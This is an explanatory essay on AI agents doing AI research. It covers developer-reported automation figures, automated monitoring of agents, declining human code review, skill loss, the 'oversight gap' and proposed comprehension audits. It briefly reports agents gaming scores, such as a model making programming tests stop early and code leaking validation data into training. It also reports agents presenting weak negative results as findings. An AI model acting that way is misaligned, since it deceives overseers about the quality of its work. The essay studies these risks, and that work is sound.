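An agent that can edit code may find ways to improve the score without improving the model, as OpenAI's model did when it made programming tests stop early. For example, code that let the validation text into the training data would lower the number of bits per byte. Practitioners used to set the limits of the search, but with an agent they need to block its access to the scoring code and the validation data, and read the changes it kept.

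### What the developers report

The companies that build the largest models use agents much more widely, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Three of Anthropic's figures give very different impressions of how much this helps:

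| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Output with AI compared with none, median estimate of 130 research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times as much |
| Speed of AI research with AI compared with none, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast |

The last figure comes from a company risk report that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, and believes its staff's estimate was also somewhat high.

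In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure, based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The company derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

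Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that OpenAI has reported similar measures, including how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what value of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

These figures measure how much work people have handed over, but not how much of it they understand. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work at the "leads" level without understanding it. They add that a count of interventions doesn't separate people who read the code from people who only saw that it had failed. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

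Software also does most of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. The second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the people reviewing its alerts saw at most about one transcript in a million. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, but no published figure shows how much.

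### Research with and without a fixed score

Agents do best when somebody has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

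Anthropic also had agents work on a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that the agents closed:

share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found methods that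 suited the test better than the problem it was meant to represent.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the fixed score away. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of which concerned TabPFN, the network that makes predictions for small tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission:

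| | First paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

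Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an agent had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. However, AI reviewers had also judged the drafts over dozens of rounds. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the original authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of designing better experiments.

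Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more encouraging but weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures may show that the models are improving, but they can't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

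For now, a practitioner can trust an agent's result roughly to the extent that the score measures what they want. A person still has to decide whether an experiment answers the question, and they need to understand the experiment to do so.

### Learning with an assistant

Practitioners used to gain much of this understanding by doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when an AI assistant does some of it. They asked 52 people who regularly wrote Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

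The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17 and is unlikely to be due to chance. The assisted group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

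Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the assisted group and sorted most of them by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
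| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more anyway. But other trials show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly because of gains among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

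An assistant can therefore help or hinder learning, and the effect seems to depend heavily on what people ask it for. All these trials measured how well people learned something new over a short period. They don't show whether an experienced practitioner forgets how to debug a training run after a year of delegating that work, which may be the more important question for companies that build large models.

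### Code that fewer people read

Programmers also come to understand code by reviewing it. In most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests.

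The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected all developers, and estimated that AI increased output by a factor of about 1.46. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

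The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. These are the study's percentages converted into counts, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

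Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is limited evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A company that pays for unlimited AI tools may also differ from most others.

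Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. For changes without visible signs of AI use, the share that a person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. By then, regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, which would explain a fall of about this size if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. Each reviewer may therefore be working as hard as ever but examining a smaller share of the code.

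*On Autopilot? (2026)* reports less review. In the projects it studied, people closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review, and contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. The two studies presumably covered different projects, so nobody can yet give a general figure for how much AI-written code goes unreviewed.

### The oversight gap

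More unread code is a problem only if someone needed to read it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people achieve. They take oversight to mean understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by catching errors.

Suppose that a team makes 100 changes a week, of which 20 are risky enough to need a careful check, and that it checks 15 of them. The gap is 5. Agents then raise the output to 300 changes, of which 60 need checking. With better tools the team now checks 40, more than twice as many as before, but the gap has grown to 20. If the agents made fewer mistakes than people and only 40 changes needed checking, the gap would close. Automation can therefore push the gap in either direction:

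| Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
|---|---|
| Researchers have more time for checking | Companies employ fewer researchers |
| Agents leave detailed logs | Researchers lose their working knowledge of the code |
| AI tools help with review | Agents produce more work, faster |
| Agents may make fewer errors | Agents may make errors that are harder to notice |

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how many serious defects got past review. They recommend using several together because each has weaknesses. For example, a count of defects includes only the defects that somebody found.

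Nobody can measure the gap itself this way, because people disagree about how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by tracking whether the need for oversight rises or falls. Bodkin and colleagues object that many of these indicators change only after automation has gone ahead, and that none has a set value at which a company should stop.

### Oral examinations for research teams

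Bodkin and colleagues propose to test people's understanding directly. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis:

1. Auditors, preferably independent ones who work inside the company for months, choose a piece of research, such as a new data set or a change to the training recipe. They pick some pieces at random and others because there are signs that nobody read the work.
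2. They study the code, the results and the records of decisions, then call in the people responsible at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person has to know the answer.
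5. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has learned what it was missing. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release anything.

The formula for random search also gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work not understood | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
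| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

A large company could afford seventeen audits a quarter, and they would almost certainly expose a widespread loss of understanding, but they would be much less reliable for ruling out a smaller one. If all 17 audits passed, the share of work that nobody understood could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding.

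Nobody has tried the procedure yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. Few outside experts could question a leading laboratory's researchers about their own work, and those who can often depend on the laboratory's goodwill for access. A company in a hurry to release a model would also have reason to want lenient auditors.

A more basic limit is that the audit doesn't require anyone to explain what happens inside the trained model or why it behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues leave this requirement out because no one in the industry could meet it. A team can therefore pass if it understands the procedure that produced a network but not the function the network learned. That would still be better than understanding neither, and it would preserve the knowledge that Lillicrap and Kording thought most useful for building the next system.

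### When one model explains another

Agents might also help people understand the function. A large model has far too many neurons for people to label, so Tigges and colleagues had agents do it. Agents could similarly summarise a thousand code changes and point out the ten that deserve attention. People then have to decide whether to believe an agent's account of something they haven't examined.

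People can check a random sample of the agent's neuron labels. If they test 100 and find five wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 2% and 11%. But a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss the few neurons involved in a rare fault. A label can also fit the examples the agent chose and fail on others, so people should choose some test cases the agent hasn't seen, including near misses, and check that switching the neuron off has the effect the label implies.

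Mistakes that two models share are harder to catch. Suppose that agents make 100 changes that each contain an error, and that an AI reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, so it should miss 20. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those, it still catches 40 of the other 50 but misses 60 in total. Its reports would look equally confident in both cases.

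In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Testing on past bugs is useful because people already know the right answers. But human engineers wrote that code, so the result provides little evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in its own code.

A better test would use faults that people found in the agents' own work by other means, such as reading a random sample of changes in full. People could also plant faults, as in AuditBench, but they should think of at least some themselves, because a model asked to invent faults may leave out the kinds it can't detect.
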